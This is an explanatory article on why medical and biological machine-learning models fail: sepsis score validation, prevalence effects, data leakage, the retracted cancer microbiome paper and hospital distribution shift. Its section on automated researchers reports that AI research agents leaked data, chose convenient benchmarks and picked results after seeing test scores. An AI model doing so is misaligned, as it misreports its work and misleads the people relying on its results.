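# Reliability of Machine Learning in Health and Biology: Robustness and Security Failures and the Research on Them

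## How does machine learning in health and biology differ from machine learning in consumer products?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program (the model) until its outputs match the examples well. Hospitals use such models to read scans and to warn staff about patients who are getting worse. Biologists use them to predict the shape of a protein, how tightly a drug will bind to it, or how a cell will respond when they switch off a gene. Patients ask chatbots, which run on language models, about their symptoms. Much of the mathematics is the same as in the systems that choose advertisements or suggest films, but the consequences of an error are often very different, and so is the chance of discovering it.

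### From examples to a decision

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025.

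The training data for a model of this kind are the records of past patients. Each record has a label, the answer the model should learn to predict, such as whether the patient developed sepsis. Developers set aside other records as test data, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. External validation is a harder check, in which researchers test the finished model on patients from another place or period.

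Before a model's score can lead to a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score at which an alert appears on a nurse's screen. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 20 meant different things at the two sites.

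Lowering the threshold at which a model flags patients catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease that it doesn't flag. A doctor looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It does not depend on any threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk turn out to have the disease.

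A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely it is that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would get an estimate of 1% or less and be advised not to have extensive surgery.

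### One model, two populations

Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 20% of 1,000 patients have the disease, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag about 260 of them, and 180 of those (69%) will have it. If only 1% have the disease, the same model will flag about 108 patients, and 9 of those (8%) will have it.

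| Among 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| True cases flagged (90%) | 180 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 990 |
| False alarms (10%) | 80 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 ÷ 260 ≈ 69% | 9 ÷ 108 ≈ 8% |

The general formula, with prevalence for the share of patients who have the disease, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

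The model is the same in both columns, and its overall accuracy is 90% in each. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that labeled every patient healthy would be right 99% of the time in the second population but would never find a case. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, warns against relying on accuracy for this reason.

The same formula applies to the sepsis model. At Michigan, where 4.1% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis, the model had 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity. These figures give a positive predictive value of 13%, which is what Wong and colleagues measured. In their comparison of four sites, the model had its highest AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Ohio, where 20% of its alerts were true. At Oregon Health & Science University its AUC was 0.85, yet 26% of its alerts were true, because sepsis was more than three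 times as common there as at MetroHealth.

Even the 60% sensitivity may be too high, because the study followed Epic's recommendation to leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the sensitivity falls to about 42%.

### Reliability, robustness and security

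Reliability is how consistently a model gives correct enough answers under the conditions where people use it. The idea comes from engineering. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute, uses an international definition of reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A model may therefore be reliable in one emergency department, with one make of scanner, without anyone knowing how well it would work elsewhere.

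Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change in a specified way. NIST's definition is broader and includes uses that nobody anticipated. That is a reasonable hope, but nobody can test a claim of robustness that doesn't specify the change. *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) attributes every model failure to a lack of reliability or robustness.

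Security is resistance to people who deliberately try to mislead a model, corrupt it or extract data from it. It overlaps with robustness, but a model whose answers remain reliable under every disturbance might still reveal details of the patients in its training data.

Changes can be natural or deliberate. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), a catalogue written partly at Microsoft, makes a similar distinction between unintentional and intentional failures. COVID-19 brought a natural change. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been no worse than before but more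 than an overstretched staff could handle.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes experiments in which security researchers deliberately altered medical scans in ways that radiologists could not see, causing models to misdiagnose them. Testing for security means looking at a model's worst-case performance, because an attacker searches for its weakest point. Average performance is still informative about natural changes, such as an epidemic.

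Accidents and attacks are not always clearly distinct. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that a carelessly cropped image or accidentally deleted text can have the same effect as an attack. They also list the many things researchers mean by robustness. The table gives the main ones, and several of the examples come from Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*.

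| Kind of robustness | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | The data vary in ordinary ways | The typical symptoms of a disease shift |
| Adversarial | Somebody manipulates inputs or training data | An attacker swaps medical terms in a clinical note |
| Group | The model meets different subpopulations | Performance drops in one age group |
| Instance | One case changes in a way that leaves the right answer the same | The same scan, slightly brighter |
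| Vendor | Data come from other equipment or protocols | A different CT scanner or radiation dose |
| Longitudinal | Time passes | Patients during an epidemic differ from those before it |
| Prevalence-shift | The disease becomes rarer or more common | The 20% and 1% populations above |
| Knowledge | The facts a model draws on go missing or change | Somebody replaces one drug's name with another's |
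| Behavioural | The model keeps interacting with people or other models | A chatbot's advice shifts over a long conversation |

Balendran and colleagues sorted 274 publications into eight concepts of robustness, including robustness to missing data and to label errors. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a medical model is robust unless it specifies the kind of robustness. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, and found no robustness test for 31.4% of them. For another third, the evidence was that the model performed about equally well on several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this evidence weak because it is generally unclear how the datasets relate to one another.

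### What is different about patients, proteins and cells

A bad film recommendation can spoil an evening, but many medical errors cause irreversible harm. The choice of threshold determines how many such errors a hospital will accept. Doctors who use ADNEX to estimate the probability of cancer often perform more extensive surgery when that probability reaches 10%. At this threshold, the expected benefit of the larger operation equals its expected harm: 0.10 × the benefit to a woman with cancer = 0.90 × the harm to a woman without it. Doctors who follow this rule therefore treat the benefit as nine times the harm and accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one on a malignant tumour.

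Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. These correspond to a range from 19 unnecessary operations per true case at the 5% threshold to 1.5 at the 40% threshold. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it concerns how bad a missed cancer is compared with unnecessary surgery. A statistical rule that weights sensitivity and specificity equally also implies a judgment about that comparison, but one that nobody has considered.

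Feedback is also slower and harder to get in medicine than in consumer products. An advertising system records within seconds whether somebody clicked, but the correct answer in medicine can take years or be expensive to establish, and sometimes it is never known. No single test establishes sepsis, so Wong and colleagues had to construct their label. They counted a patient as a case if staff had taken a culture of a body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and if a score of organ function had worsened by two points or more at around the same time. A patient whose infection no one suspected could not count as a case, however ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with a label of the same name but used a quicker, simpler organ score. Balendran and colleagues describe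 other substitutes for the truth, such as a record that a doctor prescribed a treatment, or a vote among experts where no laboratory has confirmed the diagnosis.

Medical data are also scarce, and many of the records are not independent. The developers of ADNEX needed thirteen years, from 1999 to 2012, to gather data on 5,909 patients, a number that a popular website could reach in minutes. The typical patient at Michigan received 93 sepsis scores, but these were repeated readings of one illness. Patients at one hospital share its equipment and practices, and measurements from one laboratory share its instruments. Proteins in the same family can have nearly the same shape, so a model trained on one can easily predict another. For this reason, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of principles that the UK government publishes, recommends that developers consider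 patient, site and method of data collection when they separate test data from training data.

A model's measured performance can depend on how its predictions are counted. Tuttle and colleagues analysed a sepsis model's predictions for 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. When they counted each stay once, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each prediction separately for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by stay makes the model look better in part because patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The study is a preprint, and it used the model without local tuning. With locally tuned models, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in AUC, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for predictions four hours ahead.

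Rare cases matter more in health than in consumer products. Most of the money a shop earns from its recommender comes from common tastes, so the shop loses little when the recommender fails an unusual customer. The sepsis model was built to detect a rare condition, present in only 3.3% of visits in the four health systems. Among patients under 34, Tuttle and colleagues counted 54 cases of sepsis, and the model caught 35% of them, compared with 67% among patients over 69. Fifty-four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and evidence is usually this scarce for rare groups, even though failures matter most for them. Only 15 of the 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and robustness concept that Balendran and colleagues extracted dealt with imbalance between common and rare outcomes.

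A scientific prediction can serve as evidence in later work, whereas a film recommendation has no further use once the viewer has chosen. Biologists start drug searches from predicted protein structures, often for proteins whose structure nobody has measured, and an error in the prediction then carries over into the list of candidate drugs. In medicine, Balendran and colleagues note that some datasets are too large for people to label, so researchers use language-processing software to infer the labels. The next model then learns from the software's mistakes as if they were correct labels.

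Health records and genomes also stay sensitive for life and, unlike passwords or bank cards, can't be replaced after a leak. In 2023 a hacker got into accounts at 23andMe, a company that sells DNA tests to the public, by trying passwords stolen from other websites. *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025), a notice from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, reports that the hacker gained access to personal information on 155,592 UK residents, which could include their ethnicity, family trees and health reports. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) adds that the regulator found no evidence that the hacker downloaded raw DNA files. Because the data came from customer accounts rather than a machine-learning model, the case illustrates the harm of leaking such records but isn't evidence of how often models leak them.

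Attackers' motives can also differ. Someone who games an advertising system usually wants many small payments, and a click is worth the same whoever makes it. With health data, the target can be one particular person. The ICO says the 23andMe data could be used for financial gain, surveillance or discrimination. A person who tampers with a diagnosis might want an insurance payment or might want to hurt the patient. These motives are plausible, but researchers made the altered scans that the National Academies describe, to show that such tampering was possible.

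### Where the contrast is weak

The two categories overlap, since 23andMe is a consumer company and health chatbots are consumer products. A health chatbot can reach as many people as other consumer products, and its makers can see at once whether a user liked an answer. Feedback on whether the advice was right is slow, as it is elsewhere in medicine, and the makers usually never get it or learn what the user did with the advice. The National Academies list medical consultation among the proposed uses of chat systems and report that such systems have confidently given false answers, in one case adding made-up information to a medical summary.

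Machine learning errors can also be fatal outside medicine. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to the National Academies, the car's software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, which delayed braking.

Some scientific models, however, get quick and plentiful feedback, as advertising models do. Forecasters can compare today's prediction of rain with tomorrow's readings from thousands of weather stations, so they can check their calibration every day. Sepsis models fall somewhere between weather models and those that forecast cancer. When a sepsis alert was correct, the patient typically met the criteria two to ten hours later, depending on the site, whereas a cancer forecast may take years to prove right or wrong. Daily checking helps less with the rarest events, because forecasters have about as few once-in-a-century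 floods to test a weather model on as a hospital has cases of a rare disease.

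## Why do published accuracy figures often fail to hold up?

The sepsis figures above came from external validation. Many papers offer weaker evidence because researchers train a model on part of a single dataset and test it on the rest. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy only if nothing about the test data influenced the model and the test data resemble the cases the paper makes claims about.

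Data leakage occurs when a model receives information during development that it would not have in real use. This makes its measured accuracy too high. Similarly, a pupil who has practised on the actual exam questions gets a misleadingly good mark.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, tried to count the affected papers across the sciences. They searched for reviews in which specialists had documented errors in their own field, rather than auditing most of the papers themselves. They found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and all 22 reported leakage. A systematic search was impractical because fields use different terms for the same mistakes, so they present the total as a lower bound.

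They sort the errors into eight types, in three groups.

| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mix | No test set | Researchers measure accuracy on the training examples |
| | Joint preprocessing | They fill in missing values or rebalance the classes using all the data |
| | Joint feature selection | They choose the model's inputs using all the data |
| | Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
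| Illegitimate inputs | Illegitimate features | An input gives away the answer, or would not be available in real use |
| Test data do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | A model meant to forecast trains on data from later than its test cases |
| | Non-independence | Related records, such as two from one patient, fall on both sides of the split |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out some of the cases or places that the claim covers |

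Joint feature selection is especially tempting in genomics, where a study may have thousands of genes to choose from but only a few hundred patients. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that the same two researchers keep, includes a 2022 review in which 23 of 41 genomics papers had this mistake.

As an example of an illegitimate feature, Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor who knows about the prescription doesn't need the prediction. Spotting such a feature takes medical knowledge, and one bad feature among hundreds can be enough to spoil the result.

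Some accuracy figures fail to hold up because the test data don't match the claim. In a study of tissue slides, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients, but they put observations of the same patients into both the training and the test data, so they measured performance on patients who were already in the training data. In a study of autism, researchers left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose and which a clinic can't exclude.

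### High accuracy from random numbers

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five equal parts called folds, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. They then average the error over the five rounds to estimate the model's error on new data.

A standard textbook simulation shows how one misplaced step can ruin this procedure. It has 50 imaginary patients, half of them labelled sick and half healthy, and 5,000 measurements for each patient. All the measurements are random numbers with no connection to the labels, so every possible model has a true error rate of 50%. The analyst then does the following:

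1. Pick the 100 measurements that correlate best with the labels across all 50 patients.
2. Build a classifier on those 100 measurements, which gives each new patient the label of the most similar training patient.
3. Estimate the classifier's error by cross-validation.

Over 50 runs of the simulation, the average estimated error was 3%.

The first step explains this result. With 50 patients, the correlation between a random measurement and the labels typically differs from zero by about 1 ÷ √50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such measurements, the best 100 will have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more by chance. Because the analyst used all 50 patients to choose them, these chance correlations are also present in the patients later used for testing. In one group of ten test patients, the chosen measurements had an average correlation with the labels of 0.28, when it should have been about zero.

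The correct procedure repeats the selection in every round:

1. Divide the patients into folds at random.
2. Set one fold aside and choose the measurements using only the other folds.
3. Train the classifier on those other folds.
4. Predict the labels in the fold set aside, and record the errors.
5. Repeat for each fold and average.

Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* report an estimate close to 50% in their version of the exercise when the selection happens inside each fold.

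The right approach is less clear for steps that don't use the labels. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a widely used textbook by Hastie and colleagues, allows researchers to screen measurements on the full dataset as long as the screening doesn't use the labels, for example by keeping the 1,000 that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that this is safe. Doing every step inside the cross-validation folds avoids the question and usually only adds computing time.

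Tuning can also inflate a model's reported accuracy, because the best cross-validated score among many settings is partly luck. Nested cross-validation chooses the settings with a second, inner cross-validation within each round's training data, and uses the outer fold only once, for the final score. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 settings to try, the inner search alone takes 5 × 5 × 50 = 1,250 training runs. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) describes software that enforces this procedure and cites evidence that the inflation is most severe with sample sizes in the low hundreds, which are common in medical research.

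A random split is also not enough when records are related. All of one patient's records should go into the same fold if the model will be used on new patients. A model meant to forecast next week's readings for existing patients may properly train on their earlier ones. A claim about new hospitals requires setting aside whole hospitals, and a claim about new kinds of protein requires setting aside whole protein families. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the general problem hard because researchers often don't know which of their records depend on one another.

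Even an unbiased error estimate doesn't establish which genes matter. When several genes carry similar information, a slightly different sample of patients can produce a different list. Barnard's software therefore repeats the selection on many random resamples of the training data and by default keeps only the features selected in at least 70% of the runs. The resulting model is sometimes a little less accurate than one that uses every feature.

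### The cancer microbiome paper

In 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues described what looked like a new way to diagnose cancer in the *Nature* paper *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*. They searched for microbial DNA in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequenced tumour samples, and reported that most major cancer types had their own mixture of microbes. They also reported distinguishing 69 healthy people from 100 cancer patients using only microbial DNA in blood plasma. Most of their models were between 95% and 100% accurate. The study helped to launch a company, Micronoma.

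Gihawi, Ge and colleagues began their reanalysis, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), after noticing that the models relied on microbes that made no sense in a human patient because they were known only from places such as the deep sea. Steven Salzberg, the reanalysis's corresponding author, told Retraction Watch (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024) that the most important species for identifying one adrenal cancer was a shrimp virus.

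Gihawi and colleagues found two separate errors. The first was in the microbe counts. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, and Poore and colleagues started from the fragments that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome. That software misses many human fragments, and an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million per sample remained in the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked. Poore and colleagues then compared the fragments with a database of microbial genomes that did not include the human genome. Many draft genomes of bacteria contain stretches of human DNA mislabeled as bacterial, so human fragments were counted as bacteria.

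In bladder cancer, the original data had an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, while the reanalysis found 36. For one tumour, Gihawi and colleagues rebuilt a database of *Streptococcus* genomes, including draft genomes, and compared the fragments that matched it with a complete human genome. They found that 98.1% of these fragments were human.

Inflated counts explain why the microbes appeared to be there, and the second error explains why they predicted the type of cancer so well. Samples from different laboratories differ for technical reasons, and the original team had adjusted ("normalised") the counts to remove such differences. The adjustment gave samples of the same cancer type nearly identical artificial values. For example, only one of the 17,625 samples contained any fragments of the shrimp virus, and it was not one of the adrenal cancers. After the adjustment,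 71 of the 79 adrenal cancer samples had the value 3.078874655 for this virus, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A model could find 90% of the adrenal cancers by checking this one value, even though no fragments of the virus were found in any of them.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether the adjustment alone could produce accuracy like that of the published models. They selected 66 kinds of microbe and 12,803 tumours for which every original count was zero, so the data contained no information. They replaced the zeros with the adjusted values and ran the original team's code. The new models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 had an AUC at least as high as the published ones. This result doesn't depend on which bacteria live in tumours. The accuracy came from the adjustment, which had carried the labels into the data, though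 Gihawi and colleagues could not establish exactly where it went wrong.

The original team replied in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, which argued that updated methods confirmed their main conclusion. *Nature* sent the criticism and the reply to expert reviewers and retracted the original paper that June, with the agreement of all its authors. By then, other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch. *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions are true.

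Some microbes cause cancer, such as *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach, so a weaker version of the claim could still be right, but it would need new evidence. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a recount by some of the same critics, covers 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and finds that the earlier figures were often more than 1,000 times too high. According to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review of the wider field, contamination is much less of a problem in stool samples, where microbes are plentiful, than in tumours and blood.

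By then the errors had spread, because more than a dozen later studies had downloaded the same data. *Retraction Note*, by Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, withdrew a 2022 paper that had used the data to predict cancer prognosis and drug response, after a reanalysis failed to reproduce its results. Another journal attached an *Expression of Concern* (2024) to a paper on adrenal cancer, and its authors agreed to redo their analysis.

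### The COVID-19 imaging models

The problems in the microbiome case came from errors in one dataset. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of teams built models to detect the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans, and most of these models had more ordinary flaws. Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*. They started with 2,212 studies, of which 415 remained after screening for relevance and 62 after screening for quality and documentation. They judged that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use.

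*The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, a later literature review, attributes the verdict to datasets that were too small or too mixed, poorly integrated data and insufficient validation. Some developers pooled public collections of images without realising that one collection contained another, so the same scans ended up in both the training and test data. Others used scans of children aged one to five as their examples of patients without COVID-19 and scans of adults as their examples of patients with it, so a model can score very well by telling children from adults.

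In the Princeton University list, only 16 of the 62 studies count as affected by leakage. The other 46 were also unfit for use, so a paper can keep its training and test data separate and still report a figure that means little for patients. The review covers work researchers rushed in 2020 with whatever images they could get, so its results shouldn't be read as a failure rate for medical imaging in general. However, the 62 were the better-documented studies.

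### Weak baselines and wrong targets

Papers usually report that a new model is more accurate than a simpler method, the baseline. Leakage can create this advantage too. Several teams had claimed that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the code of 12 papers on the topic and found errors in four, the same four that had reported such an advantage. When they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. Leakage had also inflated the scores of logistic regression, but the complex models picked up the false patterns more easily.

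Researchers can also make a model look better by comparing it with a weak baseline, meaning a method that is easy to outperform. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism*, reviewed machine learning for the equations that describe how fluids such as air and water move. Standard programs solve these equations step by step on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Machine learning is attractive here for its speed, so a fair test compares methods at the same accuracy or the same running time, and uses an efficient standard program. Running the standard program on a much finer grid than the task needs makes almost any other method look fast. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. These papers may have no leakage and may report their models' accuracy correctly.

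A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted each patient's health-care costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients in this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

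The researchers found this problem because they could check the scores against a separate measure of illness. Splitting the data more carefully would not have revealed it, because the test labels were also costs. The same problem could affect any label that stands in for what doctors want to know, including the sepsis definitions in the previous section.

### How far the counts generalise

By May 2024 the Princeton University list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, from 41 reviews. One review of legal research accounts for 156 papers, about a quarter. Most of the fields are medical. In the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is because medical researchers, whose errors can do more harm, put more effort into checking published work. A field missing from the list may be free of leakage, or nobody may have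 checked it.

The share of papers with errors is more informative than the total. For 20 of the 41 reviews, the list gives both the number of papers examined and the number with errors. The share ranges from 15% (18 of 122, in a review of brain imaging) to 100%, and is more than half in 11 of the 20 reviews. These rates don't generalize to science as a whole, because reviewers may have picked topics where they suspected problems, and a review that found no errors would not be on the list.

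There are also reasons to think the reviews undercounted papers with leakage. Most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code, and reading the papers would not have exposed any of the errors in the civil war studies. Data can also be hard to get. The AI Snake Oil post cites a study of about 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and 93% of them did not. Kapoor and Narayanan think 648 is a vast underestimate of the number of papers with leakage. It almost certainly is, but the share of all machine-learning papers with leakage could be higher or lower than in these reviews.

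The counts also depend on the definition of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include sampling bias, which earlier writers on leakage did not, and a narrower definition would give a smaller total. The counts do not measure how much the accuracy changed. Some leaks make a useless model look excellent, as in the simulation with random numbers, while others may make little difference.

Small test sets make accuracy figures imprecise, even without leakage. One of the civil war papers reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, which is wide enough to include both a mediocre model and an excellent one. Nine of the 12 papers they examined gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

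Inflated figures can also keep sound studies from being published. Researchers have told Kapoor and Narayanan privately that this happens in their fields, because a properly evaluated model doesn't beat the inflated results. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form with 21 questions, in which researchers must argue that their study has no leakage. The form makes false claims easier to challenge, but nobody can verify the answers without the study's code and data.

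### Automated researchers

Software has begun to do some of this research. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in which language models plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. They looked for four errors: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking data, misusing performance measures, and choosing which result to report after seeing the test scores. They found several of these, some more serious than others. The experiments used machine-learning tasks rather than patient data, so they are evidence that such systems can make these mistakes, but little evidence of how often they would do so in medicine.

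The errors were much easier to detect from the systems' code and activity logs than from the finished papers. A person who tries twenty analyses and reports the best one may leave no record of the other nineteen, but an automated system can record every run. Luo and colleagues want journals to require those records with any paper such a system produces.

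## Why does a model that works in one hospital fail in another?

A model can do badly at another hospital even if its researchers avoided every kind of leakage and compared it with a strong baseline. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Hospitals differ in their patients, their machines and how their staff record diagnoses.

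### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the information a model receives about a patient, such as an X-ray, and let y be the correct answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination of x and y. It splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The model tries to estimate p(y | x), the probability that a patient with a given X-ray has the disease. The term p(x | y) describes how X-rays tend to look in people with the disease or without it.

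| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of patients | p(y \| x) | One hospital has older patients, but people of the same age with the same test results are at the same risk in both |
| Label shift | p(y), how common the disease is | p(x \| y) | Flu is more common in one city than in another but causes the same symptoms |
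| Concept shift | p(y \| x), the right answer for a given input | Possibly p(x) | Two hospitals define sepsis differently, so the same patient counts as a case in only one of them |

Label shift is the easiest to correct. Suppose that half the patients in the training data had the disease, and that a well-calibrated model gives a new patient a probability of 0.70. The odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33. Before anyone looked at the X-ray the odds in the training data were even, so the X-ray itself multiplied them by 2.33. At a hospital where only 10% of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.33 gives odds of 0.26, which is a probability of 0.26 ÷ 1.26, or about 0.21. In general, if s is the model's score, a the prevalence in the training data and b the prevalence at the new hospital:

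Corrected probability = s × (b ÷ a) ÷ [s × (b ÷ a) + (1 − s) × (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)]

A hospital that doesn't know how common a disease is among its patients can estimate the prevalence from the share of patients the model flags. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18% of patients when 10% have the disease (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), so a hospital where it flags 18% can estimate a prevalence of 10%.

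All of this assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. If it does, sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change, because they depend only on p(x | y). So if AUC falls by more than chance would explain, something other than the frequency of the disease has changed.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) looked for shortcuts using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

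The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A program that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would get an AUC of 0.861.

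The network could easily have learned to do something similar. When the researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians put a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray to show left or right, and the marker's style varies between hospitals. Covering the markers would not have hidden the hospital, because in a typical NIH image about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

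Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia model used the hospital's identity, since being able to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that it did. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

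The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. External performance was significantly worse in only three of the study's five main comparisons. The hospitals also differed in several ways at once. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the hospital's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the gap in prevalence therefore came from a difference in definition, which the label-shift formula can't correct.

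Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified which department each image came from without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could have used the make of scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

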